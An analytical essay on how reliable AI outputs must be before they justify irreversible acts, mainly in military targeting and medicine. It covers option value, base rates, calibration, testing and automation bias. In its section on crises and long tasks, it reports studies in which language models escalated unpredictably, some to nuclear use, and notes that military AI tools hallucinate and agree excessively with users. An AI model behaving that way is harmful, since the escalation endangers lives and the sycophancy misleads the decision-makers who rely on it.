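Suppose a model marks a building as an arms depot and has a 0.9 probability of being right. Destroying a depot gains 100, and destroying a family's home by mistake loses 600. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between these values affects the choice. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average, compared with 0 for never attacking.

The commander could also keep a drone over the building for two days. Suppose this would show for certain whether it is a depot, but some of the arms would leave in the meantime, reducing the gain from 100 to 80. The commander would then attack only a real depot, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

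If the commander could get the same gain by sealing off the building, and could undo a mistaken closure at a loss of 50, acting now would be worth 85. If instead the attack remained irreversible but waiting reduced the gain by 70, waiting would be worth only 27.

| | Act now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is irreversible, waiting costs 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 | 0.9 × 80 = **72** |
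| A mistake costs 50 to undo, waiting costs 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = **85** | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| A mistake is irreversible, waiting costs 70 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = **30** | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The model's accuracy is the same in every row. The best choice changes because the rows differ in whether the commander can correct a mistake and how much harm the delay would cause.

In the top row, watching by drone for two days avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 600 = 60 but reduces the expected gain by 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the commander is better off by 42. The 60 is the value of waiting in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and the 42 is the value of the option to postpone in Dixit and Pindyck's. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent, but his proof cancels terms in a way that is valid only if someone who expected to learn nothing would also prefer to wait. In this example, such a person would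 attack at once, for an expected value of 30, because attacking two days later with no new information is worth only 12.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the commander isn't sure that the information will arrive. Suppose cloud might hide the building for both days, in which case the commander would attack anyway. Waiting is still better as long as the chance of a clear view is above 30%.

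### Why irreversible acts need stronger grounds

An AI output that is good enough to justify a reversible act may not be good enough to justify an irreversible one with the same benefits, because the output may contain a mistake nobody has found yet. Someone who finds the mistake after a reversible act can still repair some of the harm, but finding it after an irreversible act does nothing for the person harmed, so it has to be caught beforehand. If the decision-maker could have learned more by waiting, acting irreversibly now also gives up the chance to use that information.

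The example shows how large the difference can be. The table below gives the minimum probability that an output is right for acting now to be the best choice.

| | The decision-maker cannot wait | Waiting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs 50 to undo | 33% | 71% |
| A mistake is irreversible and costs 600 | 86% | 97% |

The model's 90% is enough in three of the four situations, but not when the act is irreversible and the commander has time to find out more.

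Part of the difference comes from the size of the loss, since a mistake that nobody can undo causes a loss of 600 instead of 50. Sunstein describes irreversibility in this sense as a kind of amplifier that makes a serious harm more serious. The rest comes from information. People who can undo an act can act now and still use what they learn later, while people who can't undo it have to wait to use that information. The point about information is the easiest to dispute in a particular case, because there may be nothing left to learn or no time to learn it. Even without the effect of information, the example still requires 86% for the irreversible act and 33% for the reversible one.

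Li draws a stronger conclusion, that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early to irreversible acts because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. This is a fair criticism of software that only compares acting with not acting, such as a classifier that triggers an action above a fixed cut-off. Expected value itself isn't at fault, because the 72 in the example is also an expected value, and a system that had the option to wait would choose to wait.

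Stronger grounds can mean better evidence about the system as well as a higher probability. Suppose poor testing leaves the commander unsure whether the model is right 98% or 82% of the time in this region, and the two are equally likely. Attacking now is still worth 30, the average of 86 and −26. But if a quick audit showed which figure was correct, the commander could attack at 98% and ignore the model at 82%, which raises the expected value to 43, the average of 86 and 0. If thorough testing had already established the 90%, the audit would add nothing. The same stated confidence can therefore justify acting immediately on a well-tested model but auditing a poorly tested one first.

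### Objections

Inaction can have irreversible effects too. Sunstein says environmental policy often involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Money spent on equipment to cut emissions can't be recovered, while failing to cut them can change the climate for centuries. Replacing coal with nuclear power reduces one lasting risk and may add another. Economists have used the same theory to argue both for cutting emissions early and for waiting.

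Delay can also do harm short of disaster. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that putting off an action often reduces its benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. In the example, not attacking had a value of 0, which is wrong if the arms in the depot will kill people tonight. So the argument is not a general reason to do nothing. It supports whichever choice best preserves the ability to correct a mistake, which may be to treat a patient immediately.

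People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean a lasting change for the worse that is large enough to matter. American courts have a similar rule for preliminary injunctions, which require a harm that is serious as well as irreparable. Without such a threshold, irreversibility would not help distinguish between decisions, because, as Sunstein also observes, almost every act is irreversible in some sense. Time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working.

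The objection does identify a practical danger, because the description of an act can make it look more reversible than it is. A benefits office that "suspends a payment" can restart the payment, but a family that loses its home as a result may never get the home back. When an armed force "destroys a structure", a builder can replace the structure, but nobody can bring back the people killed inside. Judging how reversible an act is therefore requires describing what it does to the people affected.

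Extreme caution can also rule out every option. If a principle forbids any step that might cause irreversible harm, and every option might, it forbids even the precautions. Li cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed a "heuristics of fear" that gives catastrophic outcomes disproportionate weight. A surgeon who applied this heuristic without limit could neither remove a possibly cancerous kidney nor leave it in.

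The value of waiting avoids this problem because it has an upper limit. In the example, even perfect knowledge is worth only 60, so the commander should stop waiting once the delay would reduce the gain by more than about 67. More generally, waiting for the next piece of information makes sense only while that information is likely to be worth more than what the delay would lose. The numbers will often be rough guesses, but people can then disagree about how much would be lost by waiting and what they might learn, which is easier to investigate than whether to be cautious.

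### Why people learn little from irreversible decisions

Irreversible decisions also make it hard to find out whether a system deserved trust. If 2% of an AI's labels are wrong, a hospital department that checks 200 of them a week will find about four mistakes a week. A commander who approves five strikes a year on the advice of a model with the same error rate will discover about one mistake in ten years, even if every mistake comes to light. By then the model, the staff and the enemy will probably all have changed.

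Many mistakes are never discovered, either because the action destroys the evidence, as a military strike can, or because it prevents anyone from seeing what would otherwise have happened. If police detain a man because software predicts that he will attack someone, and he attacks nobody, either the detention prevented the attack or the prediction was wrong. A patient who has chemotherapy after a false prediction of relapse, and stays well, looks the same as a patient whom the treatment saved. Because such mistakes look like successes, people can come to trust a poor system more with every decision.

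Staff may then base their trust on the uses where they do get feedback. If a model has picked useful sites for a thousand drone flights, analysts may come to trust it when it nominates a site for attack. The flights are evidence about the model only to the extent that the proposed attacks resemble them. An enemy who expects attacks will try harder to hide a command post than an ordinary depot, so the model may be least accurate on the most important sites.

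An organisation can still learn something without acting on the outputs. It can record what the model would have recommended while people decide without it, then compare the recommendations with their decisions once the facts are known. It can also inspect a random sample of flagged sites that nobody attacked. Such inspections tend to be slow and may be impossible in wartime.

This gives a reason to wait that the worked example left out. The two days of drone footage show whether the model was right about this building and provide evidence about the next fifty it flags. An immediate attack may destroy both kinds of evidence. Waiting is therefore more valuable when a system is new and its users have little evidence about it, and less valuable as reliable evidence builds up.

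### Hard cases

Suppose software finds signs of a slow-growing bone tumour in a patient's leg and recommends amputation. A biopsy would take a few days, do little harm and resolve most of the uncertainty, so amputating on the software's finding alone would be very hard to justify. But if the patient has gas gangrene, an infection that can destroy muscle within hours, the surgeon may have to amputate the same day. The operation is just as irreversible, but waiting for more information could kill the patient.

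With sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, waiting is harder to reverse than acting, which is the opposite of the usual case. Treatment includes antibiotics, and an unnecessary course usually does little lasting harm to the patient, while untreated sepsis can be fatal. A fairly weak AI warning can therefore justify antibiotics, though it could never justify an amputation. It still can't justify giving antibiotics to everyone, because widespread unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria, another harm that builds up from acts that seem harmless individually.

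The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines set a timing for antibiotics that largely matches the theory. They recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, if the patient is in shock or very likely has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. Doctors also try to take blood samples before the first dose, since antibiotics can make the bacteria harder to detect. They can then treat quickly and still learn later whether they were right.

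A planned strike on a warehouse is closer to the bone tumour, since it seldom has a real deadline and new images may show who uses the building. An air-defence crew facing an apparent incoming missile, however, has perhaps forty seconds. Firing at a false alarm over empty sea wastes an interceptor, but people may die if the crew holds fire and the missile is real. The crew can therefore reasonably act on an AI output much too weak to justify the planned strike.

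That reasoning fails if the object might be an aircraft. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Firing was an irreversible mistake, like hitting the wrong building. Having very little time gives a crew a reason to rely on the system, but it doesn't make the system more accurate. People have to learn what they can about its mistakes before the crew goes on duty, for example by testing how it classifies friendly aircraft.

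On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, which was automated but not AI in the modern sense, reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he distrusted the new system and expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either. He said he had never been certain the alarm was false and put the odds at about even.

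Even odds alone would have been a poor reason for Petrov to ignore the warning, but reporting an attack could also have led to an irreversible mistake. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody could recall. If he called a real attack a false alarm, the leaders would have lost part of their warning time, and perhaps many people would have died with less chance to take shelter. The country would still have had submarines and other surviving forces to respond with. Ground radar would also have detected real missiles within minutes, so waiting was almost certain to produce useful information.

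Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war that night. His judgement was reasonable given what he knew, and would have been even if the missiles had been real. Because nobody launched, investigators could look for the fault, which they traced to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

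## How reliable an output must be shown to be

The commander in the worked example knew that the model had a 0.9 probability of being right about the building, but real commanders don't get that number. A developer can report how often the model was right on a set of past images, and someone then has to work out what this implies for the building on the screen. The model's accuracy on past images can be very different from its probability of being right about that building.

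### Average accuracy and the chance that this output is right

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers. A model detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. On average it flags 47.5 launchers and 99.5 of the other 9,950 objects, so only about 32% of its 147 flags are correct:

chance that a flag is right = (50 × 0.95) ÷ (50 × 0.95 + 9,950 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32

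The model still classifies 99% of objects correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. A commander who took "99% accurate" to mean that a flagged object was almost certainly a launcher would attack about two harmless objects for every launcher. The probability that a flagged object is a launcher is only about one in three, whereas an irreversible attack in the earlier example needed a probability of at least 86%, even when the commander had no time to wait.

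The base rate is the share of the objects that are launchers. At a site where half the objects are launchers, about 99% of the same model's flags would be correct. So a test in which half the images show launchers is a poor guide to how reliable the flags will be in a search across a whole province. Petrov faced an extreme case, because surprise nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system would be false.

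To make 90% of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%. Adding a second sensor might be easier. If it had the same error rates and examined only the 147 flagged objects, it would confirm about 45 launchers and one other object. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes, and the same is true when one AI checks another.

Flags that are right 32% of the time can still be very useful for searching, because they reduce 10,000 objects to 147 and miss only two or three launchers. That is a good reason to send a drone for a closer look, which is easy to reverse, but not to attack.

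### When stated confidence is misleading

Many systems attach a confidence to each output. Such a system is calibrated if about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gave each of the 10,000 objects a 0.5% chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell launchers from other objects. A model can also be calibrated on average while being overconfident about children's scans and underconfident about adults'.

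The article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a badly calibrated experimental American program, which a general disclosed in 2021. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. This is one official's account of one test, but it shows how much can depend on the confidence a program reports. In the worked example, attacking was worth 30 at a probability of 0.9 but would be worth −425 at 0.25.

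Changed conditions also affected Project Maven, which the American military began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI and later developed into a targeting platform. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow or to tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. Scores began to recover after developers retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, but retraining took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

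A model can read an image correctly and still be wrong about what is there now if the image is out of date. A five-year-old photograph may show a barracks that has since become a clinic. Outdated intelligence reportedly contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Testing a model on current, correctly labelled images would not reveal this weakness. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports one possible remedy, an automated check that would compare target records with public maps and send any mismatch to a person.

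Enemies also try to cause errors. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An enemy who learns which features a model recognises can hide them or build plywood launchers that display them. The error rate in a test with ordinary images may be far below the error rate in combat, because the enemy is looking for cases in which the model fails.

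Finally, one error can affect many cases at once. If 200 analysts each misjudge one site in 100, they will mostly make different kinds of mistakes. A model with the same error rate might mistake a common type of water tank for a launcher and flag every such tank in the country on the same night. Inspecting a few sites first could expose the fault, but if a commander attacks them all together, nobody can use the first mistake to prevent the rest.

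### Systems that decline uncertain cases

A system doesn't have to answer every time. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should leave a character to a person. If the loss from declining is r and the loss from an error is L, the machine should give its most probable answer only when that answer's probability of being right is at least 1 − r/L.

Suppose passing a scan to a second radiologist costs 50. If a wrong label costs 200, the software should decline to label the scan whenever its confidence is below 75%. If a wrong label costs 10,000, it should decline below 99.5%. People therefore have to handle more cases themselves when errors do more harm.

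Chow's rule assumes calibrated probabilities. With a threshold of 90%, the Air Force program would have passed its wrong answers along with its right ones. Developers can make a system look accurate by having it decline nearly everything, so a hospital needs to know both the share of cases the system declines and its error rate on the rest. The declined cases are likely to be harder than average for the radiologist too, so the radiologist will probably get more of them wrong than the usual error rate suggests.

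Language models often give an answer when they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%, as in Chow's rule.

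*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should have declined to answer, such as those that lacked necessary information or relied on a false premise. Extra training in reasoning made the models 24% worse at declining, on average. Newer models may do better, but a buyer can't assume that a model that solves harder problems also declines more of the questions it should.

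### How much testing a low error rate needs

Suppose a system passes 300 tests without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have happened to occur. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore say that the result supports an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the number of trials n needed to support an upper bound p comes from

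(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Even one failure raises the number considerably.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The 95% is less reassuring when an army tests many systems and buys one that passes. If twenty companies each offered a system that failed 1% of the time, on average one of them would get through the 300 trials without a failure by luck, so its clean record would be very weak evidence that it was reliable.

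The acceptable error rate depends on how often people use the system. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson's report that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 targets a day, an error rate of 1% would produce 50 errors a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce one every two days.

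The trials also have to use the right kind of case. In the launcher example, showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.05% would take trials on about 6,000 harmless objects with no false alarms. Showing that the model misses fewer than 1% of launchers would take 300 images of real launchers with no misses. An armed force may not have that many, because pictures of an enemy's missiles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians. Developers can generate artificial images, but a model's success on these is weaker evidence of how it will perform on real ones.

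The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over ten vehicles are closer to ten trials than to 300. Testing a model on images from the same collection used to build it causes a related problem. Thomas Pingel, who studies landmine detection in aerial photographs, says in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) that scores of 80% or 90% are easy to get when a model isn't tested on separately collected images.

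Nobody can collect a fully representative set of battlefields for testing. Assaad and Dorsey (*Designing Lawful Military AI*, 2025) point out that terrain, population and the presence of civilians all vary, and that simulations cannot reproduce conditions that change during a battle. Old test results also become less reliable after a software update, because the updated model may fail in new ways, and when operators put a system to a new use. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting, where a false alarm can do far more harm. Lawyers who review new weapons face the same difficulties.

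For some outputs, no number of trials would be enough because nobody can say what counts as a failure. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares encryption with AI advice about going to war. Encryption has failed if an enemy reads a message and acts on it. But if a government attacks first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have happened. Testers could still check parts of the advice, such as the count of enemy tanks, but success on those parts would not show that the recommendation was sound.

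### Published accuracy of military image recognition

The best-known public figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These accounts don't give the number of images, the base rate or the rate of false alarms, so the 60% can't be converted into the chance that a flagged object is a real target.

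Two figures from Maven's first months seem to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts accuracy at about 80% one week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The figures may describe different places or versions of the software. They could also describe the same version, just as the model in the launcher example is right about 99% of objects and wrong in two thirds of its flags.

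The technology has probably improved a good deal since 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that by all accounts performance has improved dramatically since the army's exercises of 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. But CSIS gives no accuracy figures, and the staffing comparison is mainly evidence about labour rather than accuracy. Manson told The Wire China that the military can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of images. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking.

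*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from SCSP, an American group that works on technology and national security, is more optimistic. It argues that computer vision for analysing images is technically mature and that slow institutions are holding it back. It calls two functions proven, detecting changes across wide areas and monitoring objects over time. Analysts can use both to decide where to look, so they could well be mature enough for that purpose without being reliable enough to justify an attack.

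### Language models in crises and long tasks

Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers in imaginary wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with eight fictional countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model. On each turn, the countries chose among actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

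In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

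These results aren't error rates, because the games had no correct answers. The models were also told to play national leaders in games where nobody could die, so they might advise a real government differently. The studies are still evidence against assuming that a model that is cautious elsewhere will be cautious in a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) found that national security experts and language models broadly agreed in a simulated crisis between the United States and China but differed significantly in particular actions. As of May 2026, according to GZERO Media, the American military knew that its AI tools were prone to escalation, hallucination, bias and excessive agreement with users, and did not yet have sufficient fixes.

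Long tasks show another difference between ability and reliability. METR, a research organisation, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the length at 80% success was only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, had a shorter length at 50% (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer one at 80% (32 minutes), so the model that could do longer tasks was not more reliable on shorter ones. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but 80% success still means one failure in five, far more than 1 in 10,000. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where a failed attempt is usually easy to discard.

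### Comparing AI with the people it would replace or assist

The fair benchmark for an AI system is the process an organisation would otherwise use, including that process's mistakes and the cases it never gets to. If people doing the same work are wrong once in ten, demanding an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from software would make little sense. An analyst who is right 84% of the time misidentifies 16 objects in every hundred. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians without any assistance from Maven. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, though nobody can test this.

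Without AI, some images would never be examined. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A system can be less accurate than an analyst on each image and still find things that no analyst would have time to find. AI can also find what people overlook. During one early U.S. raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

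Comparing the reliability of AI and humans is hard in practice. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. Planning exercises can have a similar gap. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, an American Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about sixteen minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Judging which process was better would also require knowing what share of the human plans would have failed and how long it took to weed out the bad plans.

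Lower error rates don't necessarily mean less harm. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. At that pace, halving the share of strikes that hit the wrong target would still leave five times as many mistakes as before. Some of those strikes might shorten a war and save lives elsewhere, but the error rate doesn't measure that.

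So far, evidence from wars gives little support to the claim that AI targeting protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of the early use of AI in American operations in Somalia, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which rose after AI was introduced. AI didn't necessarily cause the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. Assaad and Dorsey cite reports from Gaza that systems designed to generate many targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the systems were inaccurate. How the Israeli military used the systems may have mattered at least as much as their inaccuracy.

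AI is easier to justify in tasks that can only stop or delay an attack. Software could warn that children have entered a courtyard or that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates. The commander usually loses some time if the warning is false, but a true warning may prevent deaths. A warning that is right only 32% of the time can therefore be a good reason to pause, unless false warnings are so frequent that the staff begin to ignore them.

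### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Developers of many modern AI systems cannot explain why a system produced one output rather than another. Some philosophers think this is acceptable if the system is reliable enough. Buijsman (2026) sets out their arguments, then disagrees with them, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London points out that doctors have often lacked a theoretical understanding of why their treatments work. In his view, a hospital that chose an explainable system over a more accurate one would leave some patients undiagnosed and put others through unnecessary tests.

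Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors are justified in believing the results of a reliable process even if nobody can see how it works. For them, reliability requires more than good test scores. They would reject a model that predicts criminality from photographs of faces, even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups, without an explanation of each output.

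Buijsman replies that even if only outcomes matter, the system's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because people may ignore good outputs or stop checking bad ones. Opaque systems also make mistakes that are hard to anticipate and correct. Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which was easy to understand once someone had seen it, but most faults are subtler. A person contesting a decision may accept the facts but want to dispute the reasoning, which is impossible if nobody knows what it was. Other philosophers add that people are owed reasons for decisions that shape their lives, even when the reasons would not change the result.

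Buijsman also concedes that common explanation methods, such as showing which features influenced an output, do little to improve people's decisions and don't help them predict what the system will do next. Buijsman accepts, too, that if people get better results by using an opaque system, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. Buijsman therefore asks for an explanation of the decision instead of the system. One sepsis tool suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them, so doctors can justify the diagnosis by the test results. At one health insurer, software approves straightforward claims and an employee assesses all the others without AI help, so everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from a person.

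An armed force could do the same by letting a model choose where to look but requiring analysts to justify any attack with images and intercepted messages they have examined themselves. Assaad and Dorsey go further and argue that models whose reasoning nobody can question are ill-suited to any military decision.

Much of the disagreement depends on how good the test evidence is. If a blood test has given the right result in 30,000 representative cases, an explanation of its chemistry would add little to a doctor's confidence in the next result. Systems that identify military targets seldom have such a record, so a commander needs evidence about the particular building, and an explanation can provide some. If the display shows that a model flagged a barn because of vehicle tracks, an analyst may recognise that a tractor made them. But a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the model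 reached its output could make a false alarm more convincing. The option to contest a decision afterwards, which is central to Buijsman's argument, is also worth much less when the decision is to attack, because the people inside the building can't appeal. Someone therefore has to question the reasons before the strike.

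## When a human check makes reliance safer

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually say that a person examines the case for each strike. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, told a Senate committee in spring 2026, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Hospitals and benefits offices often make the same claim about doctors and caseworkers. The implication is that it is appropriate to trust an AI output as long as a person makes the final decision, an arrangement specialists call a human in the loop.

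### What the argument assumes

A commander's approval makes a strike safer only if the commander can recognise when the AI system's output is wrong. This takes time and some information from outside the system. The commander must also be free to refuse, and must refuse when the evidence warrants it.

One weak condition can greatly weaken the check even if the others are strong. Suppose a reviewer could recognise 90% of wrong outputs given enough time, but has enough time in only 60% of cases. The reviewer then rejects only 80% of the outputs that look wrong, perhaps because rejecting one means arguing with a superior. The reviewer therefore stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%, of the wrong outputs.

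Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval may not guarantee control, because reviewers may lack the time, information or power to challenge an output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer without that power may still be blamed if a strike goes wrong.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Rosa Villar examines systems that combine phone signals, images and other data into a profile used to recommend a person as a target. A civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, so an officer needs to know what the person is doing at the time. Villar argues that a profile built from correlations leaves this context out, and that an officer who approves it isn't exercising real judgement. She doesn't object to systems that simply display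 information for people to assess. Her argument applies most clearly when the officer sees only the profile. An armed force could show the source material next to it, though this helps only if the officer has time to read it.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that calling these systems "support" assumes too much, because they can also weaken people's role in a decision.

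People can also reject a correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

### Why people stop checking

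Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. An analyst who approves a strike on a barn because software marked it as a depot makes an error of commission. An analyst who overlooks a real launcher because the software raised no alert makes an error of omission.

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst who also has to answer the radio and write reports will probably spend less time checking the software, because it seems to work without supervision.

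*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) summarises decades of research in which operators monitored automation less actively as it became more reliable, and could become less able to notice its failures. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

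One likely reason is that reviewers of a good system rarely see it fail. An analyst who reviews 100 outputs a day will see about five errors daily if 5% are wrong, but only about one every ten days if 0.1% are wrong. The analyst gets little practice at spotting errors and has good reason to expect the next output to be right. Paying less attention may be sensible when a mistake is easy to fix, but it is much harder to defend when the one bad output in a thousand leads to an attack.

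### How much a weak check leaves behind

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, so the final error rate is 1%. But a reviewer may be anchored by the output, using the AI's answer as the starting point for their own judgement. If this reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, 35 get through and the final error rate is 3.5%.

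A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse results. If developers cut the system's error rate from 5% to 2%, but the reviewers relax and catch 30% of the errors instead of 80%, the final error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the new system would need an error rate below about 1.4% before review to do better than the old one.

Reviewers also need enough time. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 7.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 outputs if nobody takes a break. That may be plenty for comparing a loan applicant's stated income with a payslip, but it is very little for finding out who lives in a house. At two hours per output, the ten reviewers could check only 60 outputs a day, and the organisation would need 167 reviewers to check all 1,000.

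### Experiments on identifying enemies

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they could change their answer after receiving a recommendation that was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

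Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and less often when they themselves had done well in practice.

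Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested rather than still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

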